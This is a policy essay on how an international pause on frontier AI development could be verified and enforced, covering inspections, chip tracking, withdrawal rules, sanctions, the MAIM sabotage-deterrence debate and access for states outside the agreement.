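A long pause may need limits on research, and Scher lists 28 measures that could help enforce them. The measures work best with organisations that have declared themselves. Auditors could work permanently inside a company such as OpenAI, software could search its code for forbidden experiments, and the company could register its plans in advance. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could begin soon, but most checks on what chips are doing still need development.

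A researcher working in secret would need very little equipment. Scher cites a study of the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. It found that developers came up with about half of those methods using fewer than eight H100-equivalents, or around 10²¹ FLOP in total. At 40% utilisation, eight H100s perform that many operations in less than four days. Scher knows of no way to find all clusters this small.

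Inspectors can count chips without knowing what the chips will be used for, but to enforce a limit on research they have to judge whether an experiment could make AI more capable. Even the researcher may not know this in advance. A definition of restricted research broad enough to cover every such experiment would also cover harmless work, and narrowing it would exclude some of the experiments it was meant to cover.

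However, inspectors can detect the use of a new method more easily than its discovery. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in larger ones, so researchers eventually have to test new ideas on big clusters, where inspectors could review the code for unfamiliar methods. These reviews would keep members from applying discoveries on the largest machines, though not from making them.

Legal limits would also discourage people who could not be sure of escaping detection. Scher guesses that making the research illegal would cut the effort put into it to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If progress fell in proportion, a threefold yearly improvement in methods would shrink to at most a factor of 3^0.1, or about 12% a year. On the earlier figures, that would be slow enough for a ten-year agreement, but the guess is speculative and assumes that humans, not AI systems, still do the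 research.

Scher warns that software that monitors researchers could also help governments carry out political repression. This risk is a reason to prefer limits on chips wherever they are enough, particularly in an agreement that includes authoritarian states.

### Why more compute leaves less time to respond

Detecting a violation helps only if other states still have time to act. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, uses a model of two countries to show why that time shrinks during a pause. Both countries stop improving their AI, with one six months behind the other, but keep adding chips. The later the follower secretly resumes development, the faster it catches up, because it has more chips.

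In Gan's example, compute doubles every six months. The follower would need 12 months to catch up if it cheated at the start of the pause, 8.6 months if it cheated a year later, and 5.7 months if it cheated after two years. The leader would see the same gap in capability throughout, so the gap is a poor guide to how much time the leader would have to respond.

Gan then asks how much monitoring would make cheating a bad bet. Each country values a mutual pause at 2.5, a successful secret advance at 3.2 and an open race at 1.0. If inspectors expose a cheat in time, the other country restarts development and both are back in the race. Let *m* be the average number of findings a month that monitoring would produce against a cheat, and *w* the number of months left to respond. The chance of exposure in time is 1 − e^(−mw), and cheating does not pay if:

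m × w ≥ ln((3.2 − 1.0) ÷ (2.5 − 1.0)) ≈ 0.383

Monitoring costs each country 27 × *m*, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from avoiding a race. So *m* can be at most 1.5 ÷ 27, or about 0.056, and *w* must be at least 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time falls to that level in month 18.9. After that, enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost each country more than it gains from the pause.

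The table shows how the date moves when Gan changes one part of the example at a time.

| Change | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
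| The follower has as much compute as the leader and learns nothing from it | Never |

Equal safety research helps by making the pause safer, which raises its value from 2.5 to 2.6. The example also ends at month 31.8, because Gan assumes a three-year pause, and after that month the pause would end before a secret advance could succeed. Adding safety research to cheaper monitoring would therefore not move the date any later.

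Compute growth and the cost of monitoring affect the result most. Gan chose the values and costs to illustrate the argument rather than estimating them, so the months do not forecast how long a treaty would last. The example also fixes the time to respond to a cheating leader at 12 months. If that time also shrinks as compute grows, and a year of secret progress is enough to win, cooperation lasts only until month 12.4.

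Another assumption is that the threat to restart is believable. The scenario behind the model puts the chance of catastrophe in an open race at 80%. If the calculation includes that risk, the leader would at first rather tolerate cheating than race, and cooperation can hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

Deterring a rational cheat also takes less monitoring than catching most cheats. At the start of the example, the minimum monitoring needed for deterrence has only a 32% chance of exposing a secret advance in time. A 90% chance would require ln(10) ÷ 12, or about 0.19, findings a month, more than three times the rate the two countries would pay for. A government that thinks one secret project could kill millions would want a much higher chance of exposure than 32%, but would have to value the agreement more highly to pay for the extra monitoring.

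An agreement could slow the decline in response time that Gan describes by limiting growth in the number of chips as well as training. If the number of chips stayed fixed and no new methods appeared, the time to respond would stop shrinking. Otherwise, inspections have to become faster as the pause goes on.

### When inspections reveal too much

Gan counts the resources that monitoring requires but leaves out the secrets it may reveal. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the risk of revealing those secrets is the main obstacle to arms control. Inspections have to show enough to prove that a state is complying without helping a rival attack that state or win an arms race. Sometimes no level of inspection meets both conditions.

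In their model, a state that arms in secret has a chance *p* of succeeding in each period. If it has not yet succeeded, monitoring exposes it with probability *t*. Being caught costs it a reward *S*, success brings a gain *G*, and the attempt costs *k*. If future gains count as much as present ones, the state will comply when:

(p + t × (1 − p)) × S ≥ p × G − k

Suppose that *S* is 2, *G* is 10 and *k* is 0.2. If the chance of success is 10%, monitoring has to catch at least a third of attempts. If the chance is 20%, it has to catch 88%. Suppose also that any inspections able to catch more than 60% of attempts would reveal so much that the rival would rather exploit the information than keep the agreement. A deal is then possible if the chance of success is 10%, but not if it is 20%.

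Coe and Vaynman find the same problem in real negotiations. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without inspections, because spies could see a battleship during the years it took to build. Limits on armies and aircraft would have required inspections, which Britain refused partly because they would have revealed its shortage of equipment. Better satellites later made possible the first limits on American and Soviet strategic missiles.

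The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles shows how careful design can help. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised it could not accept them itself. The two sides settled on narrower inspections, including a sensor at a missile factory that could detect banned missiles as they left without revealing the design of permitted ones.

Counting AI chips is easier than checking what they are used for. Large data centres are visible from above, but the same chips may serve customers, spies and the military. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) warns that an inspector checking their use could learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power and which sites do national security work. Exempting military sites would avoid that, but a state could then hide a forbidden training run in them. The parties could instead allow each military a fixed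 number of exempt chips, too few to complete a training run above the agreed limit while the agreement lasts.

*The Manhattan Trap* is more hopeful about a ban on superintelligence. It argues that inspectors could distinguish a superintelligence project from most civilian AI, and that no economy yet depends on superintelligence. This argument is plausible for the very largest training runs, but weaker for a low limit on training size, which would cover many ordinary commercial projects.

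Better technology does not necessarily make agreement easier. Daley points out that AI can find violations in a small amount of data, but can also extract secrets from the same data. A government that fears this will share less, which leaves its rival more uncertain and likely to demand more access. The proposed remedy is to design each check so that the inspected state can verify what inspectors collected and kept.

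Technical evidence can't settle how much uncertainty is acceptable. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a nuclear test ban and the United States asked for seven. Daley notes that both numbers were political judgements. The treaty signed that year didn't ban underground tests, the category that needed inspections. American and Chinese negotiators would face a similar choice over how large a secret training run they could accept missing.

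### Who inspects when there are two parties or many

Two rivals can do much of the checking themselves. The United States and China both have satellites and spies, and each could let the other inspect its sites in return for the same access. Each government can act on its own evidence without first convincing an international body. Earlier arms treaties made such checking easier by forbidding each side to interfere with the other's monitoring.

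The drawback is that everything an inspector learns goes straight to the rival. Daley proposes that the United States and China set up a joint technical office to receive the data and report only possible violations. They would still have to agree on what the office may see. A government could tolerate a violation by one of its own companies, but Koopmanschap and Barten do not examine how each country would check that the other enforces the rules at home.

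Mutual inspection becomes harder to manage as more states join. Two states that inspect each other need two sets of inspections, but ten would need 90. A single agency inspecting all ten would need only ten sets. It would also give states without spy satellites a source of evidence other than the United States or China.

An agency can in principle solve the problem that Coe and Vaynman describe, because it can see a state's secrets and tell the other members only whether that state is complying. But members have to trust the agency to keep those secrets. After the Gulf War, the United States reportedly used UN inspections in Iraq to gather intelligence while it was trying to overthrow Saddam Hussein. Iraq obstructed inspectors' visits to his palaces and security service, partly to protect him, and American officials took this as evidence of hidden weapons. An AI agency would need strict limits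 on what its staff may collect and report, especially staff from rival states.

The agency would also need rules that members consider fair. If inspectors chose sites in proportion to the chips each site holds, every state would face the same rule, even though most visits would go to the United States and China. A company in a smaller state should have the same protection for its trade secrets as an American one.

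Members would also need a way to investigate suspicions. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member can request a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse. No member has used this power, so an AI agreement should not rely on governments being willing to accuse each other. Scher suggests that an international judge could approve searches and a researcher's home country could supervise interviews. These safeguards make abuse less likely, but each takes time, and in Gan's model even a short delay can matter.

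A mixed arrangement would probably work best. The United States and China could keep monitoring each other directly and leave most of the verification in other states to the agency. Scher and Thiergart observe that verification is easier when a few governments hold most of the chips, which gives members another reason to limit sales to outsiders. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) predicted that states would accept less of a burden from checks on AI than from checks on nuclear weapons, because AI security was a lower priority, but said this could change as the dangers became more pressing.

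### Watching states that have not joined

Members of an agreement can learn a good deal about a state outside it without that state's consent. They can photograph its data centres from space, follow chip sales, look for payments to rent computing power, and read what its researchers publish. But they would need access to its airspace to fly over the sites, and would usually need help from its power companies to read its electricity records.

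Members can use this information to estimate how much computing an outsider could have done, even if nobody knows what it did. Suppose satellite images suggest that a site uses 200 megawatts. That would power about 140,000 H100s at 1.4 kilowatts each. Together, the chips could perform about 4.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, so the site would need almost three years to reach 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Newer chips do more work with the same electricity, so members would have to combine the images with sales records. Even then, they would have to allow for better training methods, which need less computing for the same result.

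Suppliers can learn more through conditions of sale like those Belfield proposes, such as audits and location checks, though these would cover new chips better than old ones.

Once Huawei has chips to export, American sales records will no longer cover all the chips bought by states outside the agreement. If the United States and China told each other about their sales to those states, they could track most new chips without those states' consent, even if neither let the other inspect its data centres.

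## How to make members and outsiders comply

Members will keep an agreement as long as each believes that the others are keeping it and that it would gain little by cheating. Outsiders have made no promise, so members have to offer them something, deny them something or threaten them. Access to technology has changed the behaviour of states that depended on it, while sanctions have a mixed record. Sabotage and bombing have more often delayed weapons programmes than ended them. Denying a state access to technology gives it a reason to build its own AI, so denial works best when the state knows how to regain access.

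### Reciprocity and staged commitments

Under reciprocity, each member keeps its limits while the others do and stops if they cheat. This works only if members care enough about the future. Suppose that a year of joint restraint is worth 3 to a state, a year of racing is worth 1, and the year in which it cheats is worth 5. Let *δ* be how much next year counts compared with this one. Keeping the agreement is better than cheating once and then racing if:

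3 ÷ (1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ ÷ (1 − δ), or δ ≥ 0.5

If cheating were worth 20, *δ* would have to be at least 0.89. If cheating made the cheater permanently dominant, the others could no longer punish it by racing, and reciprocity would fail. RAND models the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can, as a similar choice in which a government weighs the benefits of being first against the risks it sees.

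Negotiators can make each breach less tempting by dividing an agreement into stages. Two governments could register their chips, then open some sites to inspectors, then stop building new clusters, and cap training only after that. If one state cheated early, it would gain little because the other would have given up little. Scher and colleagues include a version of their draft that slowly phases in the full limits. The first steps should be ones that both sides can reverse at about the same speed, such as switching off chips under seal.

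The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran worked this way at first. Iran removed about two thirds of its centrifuges and shipped out most of its enriched uranium before other governments lifted their main sanctions. But the United States left the agreement in 2018, even though inspectors had found that Iran was complying. Iran kept to the limits for about a year, then began to break them one at a time. Requiring Iran to act first had protected other governments against Iranian cheating, but it gave Iran little protection against a new American president leaving the agreement.

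### Withdrawal and penalties for members

States rarely accept limits on their security without a right to withdraw. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member leave after three months' notice if it explains which extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. North Korea gave notice in 1993 but suspended it one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. When it announced its withdrawal again in 2003, it claimed that it had to wait only the one remaining day. An AI agreement should require a state that suspends its notice to give the full notice period again if it later decides to leave.

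Three months would be too short for an AI agreement in any case. If China left and used all of its estimated 3.5 million H100-equivalents, it could complete a run of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in:

(5 × 10²⁷) ÷ (3.5 × 10⁶ × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 3.6 × 10⁶ seconds, or about six weeks

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues requires a year's notice before a state withdraws, which would give the other members time to negotiate or prepare. A notice period helps them only if the departing state's chips stay under inspection until it ends. The draft also requires the departing state to give up its large clusters. The other members could probably enforce this against a small state that depended on them for chips and trade. They could not force the United States or China, so compliance by either would be almost entirely voluntary.

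The main penalty for breaking a two-party agreement is the agreement's collapse. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a missile banned by their 1987 treaty. It spent almost five years trying to get Russia to comply, then withdrew in 2019, which left both countries free to build such missiles. The collapse of an AI agreement would likewise return both countries to the race to develop advanced AI. The two governments could use smaller penalties, such as tariffs or a halt to chip sales, but these would tie the agreement to every other dispute between them.

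A larger group can punish a violator and keep the limits in force for everyone else. Members could stop selling the violator chips, suspend its vote or withdraw its access to shared models. Punishing only the violator avoids the harm to innocent members that Oye warns about. The Non-Proliferation Treaty survived North Korea's departure, and the Security Council imposed sanctions on North Korea after its first nuclear test.

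Supplier states could even put some pressure on the two leaders. The United States also relies on Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories, but Taiwan would hesitate to use this power against the country it relies on for protection. China is less exposed because suppliers already withhold much of what it wants.

### What can change an outsider's course

The table lists the measures from mildest to most severe. Members would normally begin with the first two and keep the others in reserve.

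| Measure | Who must cooperate | Cost to members |
|---|---|---|
| Access to chips, models and shared benefits | States whose companies make or run them | Money, and a greater risk of leaks |
| Conditions on that access | All major suppliers, so that none offers easier terms | Lost sales and the work of inspection |
| Sanctions | The outsider's main trading partners and banks | Lost trade, and resentment among states that must join in |
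| Sabotage | At least one state with the necessary spies and skills | Possible retaliation, and less trust in inspectors |
| Force | A military that can reach the sites, often with help from neighbouring states | Deaths, and possibly a wider war |

The closest evidence on access comes from the United Arab Emirates. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the country accepted American export conditions and limits on its technology cooperation with China in return for an AI partnership. A rich state was thus willing to change its partners to get chips, but it did not give up developing AI, and the partnership helps it do more. South Korea's 1976 decision to abandon a French reprocessing plant is better evidence that a state will give up a project, but South Korea also depended on American troops. Scher and colleagues would therefore offer outsiders security as well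 as AI infrastructure for permitted uses.

Sanctions probably helped to bring Iran to the 2015 agreement. American and European measures cut its oil exports by roughly half after 2012, and several Asian buyers reduced their purchases. Sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear program, because the country had less trade to lose and kept getting supplies from China. Sanctions on an AI developer would therefore work best against a state that trades widely, if its main customers joined in. They would also have to work much faster than they did on Iran, which reached the agreement nine years after the first UN sanctions in 2006. By the earlier estimate, the best-equipped outsider might need only 14 months to match the members, so the members would have to agree on the sanctions before that outsider began.

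*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) cites sabotage of the German, Iranian and North Korean nuclear programmes as precedents for sabotage of AI projects. None of these cases is strong evidence that sabotage alone can stop a state. Germany never committed the resources that the United States put into its bomb, Iran kept adding centrifuges, and North Korea built nuclear weapons.

Force has a similar record. Iraq began a larger secret programme after Israel bombed its reactor in 1981. Syria did not rebuild the suspected reactor that Israel destroyed in 2007, although the civil war that soon followed may be part of the reason. After Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment sites in June 2025, inspectors could no longer account for much of its highly enriched uranium.

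An attack on a data centre could destroy chips that an outsider could not replace, but it would not destroy copies of a trained model stored elsewhere. Members have a much safer option if outsiders rent computing power from members' companies instead of owning it, because a member government can order its company to switch off the machines.

### Deterrence by the threat of sabotage

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI co-founder Alexandr Wang proposed that great powers deter each other by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects. They argue that no great power would wait while a rival built superintelligence, because it would expect either to be dominated or to suffer when the rival lost control. They call this form of deterrence mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. A state would escalate from covert interference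 with training to physical attacks on data centres, giving its rival a chance to back down at each step.

The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the theory that nuclear powers don't attack because the victim would strike back. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calculates how much a first nuclear strike would have to be worth before it made sense. If *π* is the chance that the strike destroys the other side's arsenal, *D* is the damage from retaliation and *I* is the cost of the attempt, the minimum is:

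V = (I + (1 − π) × D) ÷ π

If *D* is 100 and *I* is 10, a strike with a 90% chance of success must be worth about 22, and one with a 10% chance must be worth 1,000. The paper argues that the loser of a race to AGI would have no way to retaliate, so fear of retaliation would not restrain the leader. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that MAIM depends on a rival disrupting the project before it succeeds, not on retaliation.

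Governments that would use force to stop a rival's AI project need to know when to act. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* points out that AI research has no trigger as unmistakable as a nuclear attack. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) warns that a developer could automate its research gradually, with no single step serious enough to justify an attack. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) and Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* doubt that governments can track a rival's progress reliably enough.

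Hendrycks and Khoja propose setting the trigger at the point where a large fleet of AI systems designs the next generation without human help. They expect this stage to last months or years before it produces superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. They also argue that a vague threat can deter, since nobody has tested how destructive a cyberattack on American infrastructure would have to be to bring a nuclear response. But the share of research done by AI is visible mainly to the developer, whereas a failed power grid is obvious to everyone. They suggest that the threat of sabotage might persuade a rival to allow inspections, but MIRI calls this reasoning circular, because a state would need some of the information inspections provide to make the threat credible.

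Sabotage may also do too little damage. MIRI notes that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's enrichment plant, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have hit. A developer can restart a damaged training run from a saved copy, and a government can spread its chips among several sites. Mazarr adds in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that today's largest data centres are too big and hot to move underground easily, that many laboratories have poor security, and that protecting them would take time and money a developer needed for the race.

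That answer holds only while the sites remain vulnerable. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if developers learn to protect their projects from covert sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes will remain. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) object that a threatened state loses its project whether it gives it up or has it sabotaged, so it may as well continue. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats would still push the state towards less dangerous methods and show others whether it was willing to negotiate.

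Mazarr fears that each side would grow more suspicious of the other and might start a war over a false alarm. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this danger comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist even without their proposal. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) gives their reply some support by arguing that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to become a war. Still, a standing threat to attack adds a specific way for a war to begin.

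Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, gives a rough estimate of whether the threat would work if the United States led the race. He puts the chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless at 70%. If so, he gives a 60% chance that Chinese attacks would delay American development by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down:

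0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 25%

These are his personal judgements. He acknowledges that the steps affect each other, because China would be less willing to attack if it expected the United States to fight back. He adds that even a successful standoff might not last without verification.

Mazarr would have the United States and China improve their intelligence gathering, make their societies harder to harm, and promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favour making the AI industry more resilient. Resilience would reduce the temptation to strike first, but it would also protect a state that broke a limit. Two states that harden their data centres would therefore need stronger inspections inside those centres.

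Sabotage is a poor basis for an agreement between the United States and China, since each could survive most attacks and retaliate. It would be more effective against an outsider with one large site and no way to replace its chips, but members would still need a trigger for sabotage that they could detect early. MIRI suggests the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, which both come long before an AI system can do research by itself.

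### When a refusal makes a state build its own

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to get licences before letting any foreign person use its Mythos and Fable models. The company could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the department exempted certain trusted partners two weeks later and that international access to the more widely used model returned on 1 July. President Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight.

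Woodward and Rogoyski compare this with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately reduced the accuracy of the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and could still deny access in a crisis. Europe built Galileo, China built BeiDou and Russia revived GLONASS, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. Europe built its own system despite its alliance with the United States because it could never be sure that the Americans would keep their promise of access.

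The comparison shows why a threat to withhold AI can weaken over time. If members use it often, or for reasons unrelated to the agreement, other states will pay for alternatives. However, Galileo began its first services only in 2016, and copying a navigation system was easier than keeping up with an AI frontier that moves every few months. Many national AI programmes also began before June 2026, so it is too early to say how much the American order added to them. Woodward and Rogoyski themselves doubt that any state other than the United States and China is on course to develop frontier AI independently.

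### The options of a rich state refused access

A hypothetical state has $10 billion to spend on AI, but few researchers and no chip industry. The members have refused to sell it advanced chips or let it use their best models. The table combines the costs given by Woodward and Rogoyski with earlier estimates of what the state would get.

| Option | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the members' conditions | Less freedom to work with other suppliers, and regular inspections | Chips and models that members could withdraw again |
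| Run an open-weight model | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | A model several months behind the frontier, while developers keep publishing |
| Adapt that model to national needs | Less than $10 million per model | Better results in local languages and special fields |
| Build a cluster of 100,000 chips | $3–5 billion, 130–180 megawatts of power, and staff | A run the size of Grok 4's in about five months if they perform like H100s |
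| Build a chip industry | More than ten years of investment | Eventual independence from suppliers |

The state could start with an open-weight model such as Kimi K3. In July 2026, American and British government testers ran that model on a 32-step simulated attack on a company network. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, and completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so six or seven times. The state would have useful AI at once, but would be at a clear disadvantage in cyber operations. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to store such models on their own machines, because a foreign government could block a download site as easily as a paid service.

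The state could also afford to match an older frontier model. On the earlier threefold estimate, 34,000 H100s can now match Grok 4. At the cluster price in the table, they would cost $1.0–1.7 billion, well within the budget, but the state would have to get them past the controls. Smugglers are estimated to have brought far more chips into China, and 34,000 is about 5% of that number. A large smuggling effort might succeed, especially if only some suppliers enforced the ban. The state could also offer to finance another country's data centre, or wait until China had chips to export.

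Keeping up with the frontier would be much more expensive. A one-gigawatt data centre costs nearly $40 billion, four times the state's budget, and its chips would soon fall behind. The state would also have to recruit researchers who had recently trained frontier models. Its best choice is probably to run open models now, train staff, and negotiate with both the United States and China for something better.

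Members can influence that choice. If they refuse access permanently, the state has good reason to spend its money on smuggling, theft or Chinese chips. Publishing conditions that it could meet within a year would let it weigh a definite offer against a costly and uncertain project. The offer also has to be safe for the members, which favours supervised use of models over the sale of chips.

### Fairness and shared benefits

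It would be hard to defend letting some states develop frontier AI while permanently barring others. The barred states would have to trust the others not to use their advantage in trade, espionage or war. Indian officials called a similar division under the Non-Proliferation Treaty "nuclear apartheid", and India built its bomb outside the treaty. Poor states would have another complaint, because they did little to create the danger and might benefit most from AI that improves medicine, teaching and farming.

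The objection is strongest against states that keep advancing while they hold others back. It is weaker against an agreement that also stops the leaders, because every state then faces the same limit on development. Even then, the United States and China would start with the most chips and the best existing models, and the draft by Scher and colleagues would give them control over changes to the rules. An agreement based on that draft might last for decades, long enough for a temporary advantage to seem permanent.

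An agreement could allow any state that meets published standards of security and inspection to develop frontier AI, instead of listing favoured countries. This would be fairer, but each new developer would add another place from which a model could leak. If the aim is to keep a dangerous capability from spreading at all, it is safer for members to share the benefits of AI and decisions about the limits with other states than to share the right to exceed those limits.

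MIRI recommends more research on combining threats with credible promises of shared benefits. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that most states need reliable access to capable models more than they need a frontier developer. They want governments that control access to publish their criteria, consult allies before cutting them off and offer remedies afterwards. They also recommend regional computing centres, so that small states can share facilities none of them could afford individually.

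Members could give a hundred states basic access by providing each with a $100 million computing site for government and essential services. This would cost $10 billion, about a quarter of the price of a one-gigawatt data centre. But at about $500,000 for 16 H100s, $100 million could buy around 3,200 of these chips, ten times the number needed to reach Scher and colleagues' training limit in 90 days. Members would therefore have to inspect the sites or supply machines that can run models but can't easily be combined to train them.

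States would also need protection against a sudden change in a supplier's policy. The International Atomic Energy Agency keeps a reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan that a member in good standing can buy if its normal supply fails. An AI agreement could create a similar reserve of computing time and approved models, run by an agency in several countries. A state that followed the rules could use it if a supplier cut off access without cause. Unless the United States and China gave up any veto over its use, the states most worried about being cut off would have little reason to rely on it.
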